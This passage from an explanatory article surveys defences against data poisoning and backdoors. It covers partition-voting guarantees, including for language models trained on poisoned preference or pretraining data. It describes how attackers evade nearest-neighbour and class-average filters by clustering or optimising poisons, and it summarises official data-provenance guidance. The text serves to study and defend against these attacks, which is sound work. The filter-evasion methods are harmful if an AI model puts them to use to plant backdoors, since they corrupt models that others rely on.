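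The loss of accuracy was a bigger problem. A single model was right 52.53% of the time, while three models voting together were right 35.92% of the time and 16 models 18.29%. Even when all 16 models agree, their vote withstands at most eight added training examples.

The vote can help beyond its guarantee, because one poisoned example is rarely enough to change a model. Wang and Feizi planted a simple backdoor using mislabelled images with a large black patch. With 32 poisoned images, the backdoor's success rate fell from 70.27% for one model to 22.51% for 16 models. With 384, it stayed above 97%. Splitting the data reduces the number of poisoned examples in each part but leaves their share about the same, so the defence works when an attack depends on the number.

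Wang and Feizi suggest choosing the number of parts by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs to reach the desired accuracy. In an imbalanced dataset, the rarest class would set the limit. If a model needs 50 pictures to learn what a lynx looks like and the developer has 100, the data can support at most two parts, which give almost no protection.

Later work has improved the guarantee. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets the models' training sets overlap in a planned way. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round in which every model votes for one of the two leading classes.

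Suppose 50 models give 20 votes to "frog", 15 to "cat" and 15 to other classes. The plain vote withstands two poisons. If 12 of the 15 remaining models rank "frog" above "cat", the second round ends 32 to 18, and overturning it would take at least seven poisons. The actual guarantee may be lower, because the attacker could also change which classes reach the second round.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops the assumption that one poisoned example can always change a model's vote. For very wide networks, it calculates how many wrong labels each model can withstand. If changing a vote took three wrong labels instead of one, an attacker who needed ten votes would have to change 30 labels. The calculation gave stronger guarantees with notably fewer partitions, so each model could train on more data. The guarantees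 cover only wrong labels.

Such gains may have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn from as few examples as possible. If the conjecture is right, large improvements will have to come from models that need less data.

Language models can also vote on each token. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested this with 20 models of about a billion parameters each, after an attacker had manipulated 10% of the preference training data. When the attacker's chosen subject was Donald Trump, the attack success rate fell from 35.7% for a single model to 1.49% for the vote. This reduction was measured but isn't guaranteed, because 10% is far more poison than 20 votes can provably withstand.

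Nobody has published such a test for the pretraining of a large language model. Splitting a corpus into 20 parts would leave about 12 of 250 poisoned documents in each, well below the 100 that failed to poison a model in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But for every answer, the developer would have to run 20 models, each trained on a twentieth of the text.

### Attackers who know the filter

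Partition voting keeps its guarantee even when the attacker knows exactly how it works. Filters usually have no such guarantee, because they rely on a difference between poisoned and clean data that the attacker can try to remove.

Koh and colleagues explain how their attacks got past two types of filter. One, a nearest-neighbour filter, removes examples that are far from others, so the attacker puts several poisons in the same place. If the filter measures the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, six identical poisons all have a distance of zero and look normal.

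Another type of filter compares each example with a summary of its class, such as the average. A few poisons barely move the average, so the attacker can work out in advance which examples will pass, then use optimisation to find the ones that cause the most errors. Against linear classifiers, a few distinct poisons, repeated many times, could do as much damage as a varied set. On film reviews, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 12% to 29% despite the filters.

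The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, which is more than most outsiders know. Even so, the results show that a filter can do very well against existing attacks and still fail against a new one. The filters stopped every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried, but none of those attacks had been designed to evade a filter.

Changing an attack to evade a filter sometimes weakens it. In one test of TraceGuard, an attacker changed both the pictures and the wording, and the filter caught only 1% of the poisons. But the attack's success rate without any filter also fell, from 87.40% to 8.07%. Splitting the poisons between two wordings, as described earlier, evaded the filter without such a drop.

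Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker would not know which images the expert will verify, but could make the poisons differ from one another so that two confirmed examples give little information about the rest. Each poison might then be less effective, though it is unclear how much this would weaken the attack.

### How researchers test defences

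In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used the full ImageNet. Most relied on old dirty-label attacks with visible triggers. Few reported the defence's running time, and most did not discuss its effect on a model without a backdoor. The introduction states that researchers almost never test attackers who adapt to the defence, but by the review's own count, about 58% of the papers considered such an attacker.

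Abad and colleagues ran about 3,000 experiments with 16 defences and five attacks. Many defences that worked on MNIST failed on ImageNet, where they either left the backdoor in place or sharply reduced the model's accuracy. Only Meta-Sift worked on ImageNet, with attack success rates of at most 1% and accuracy of roughly 66–80%. On CIFAR-100, it stopped the clean-label attack Narcissus only by reducing accuracy to below 10%.

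Meta-Sift was also the filter that left 35–40% of attacks successful in the comparison with SAGE. The results don't contradict each other, because the two teams used different attacks and Han and colleagues let Meta-Sift remove only 1,000 images. But a developer should not choose a defence based on a single table of results.

Small classes made it difficult to test clean-label attacks fairly. Poisoning an entire CIFAR-100 class affects only 1% of the dataset, and an average ImageNet class makes up only 0.1% of its dataset. Abad and colleagues therefore could not run Narcissus at the higher poisoning rates they used for dirty-label attacks.

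By the review's standards, the tests of SAGE were better than most because they used clean-label attacks and reported both running time and the number of clean images lost. But they covered only small images and included no attacker who tried to evade the filter.

### Official guidance on data provenance

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on protecting AI data. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners, recommends recording where data came from and what has happened to it since. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, particularly encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read the advice.

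Under the guidance, developers should keep a signed record of every change to the data. People can add entries to this record but not alter old ones. Whoever revises the data should sign the new version. Developers should check the database's certificate before each training run, and stop the run and audit the data if the check fails. For web datasets, the guidance adopts the hash checks and snapshot changes that Carlini and colleagues proposed.

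Developers should also consider requiring suppliers to state formally that their datasets and models are free of *known* compromised data. This makes suppliers more accountable, but a supplier who hasn't noticed a clean-label attack can honestly make this statement. Signatures on files are similarly limited, because a dishonest supplier can sign a poisoned file.

For web crawls, the agencies back Carlini and colleagues' idea of trusting only captioned pictures that appear on many sites. They advise organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it until better infrastructure exists. To follow this advice, companies that build large language models mostly from Common Crawl would have to give up most of their data or check far more of it. The agencies accept that nobody can yet prescribe exact filtering methods and call filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

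Some of the guidance's technical advice needs qualifying. It suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisons when there are only a few of them. Five months later, the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues showed that this may not help against a backdoor. The guidance also recommends combining several models, but this gives the protection described above only if the models are trained on separate data. Finally, it suggests treating sudden changes in performance as a sign of an attack, which would miss most backdoors and single-image attacks because they leave accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged.

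Good records are most useful after someone has found a poisoned example. A developer who can trace one bad image to a supplier, account or domain can examine everything else from that source, including poisons that no filter would flag. That search could also supply the confirmed examples that SAGE needs, and the records would show which models had trained on the data.
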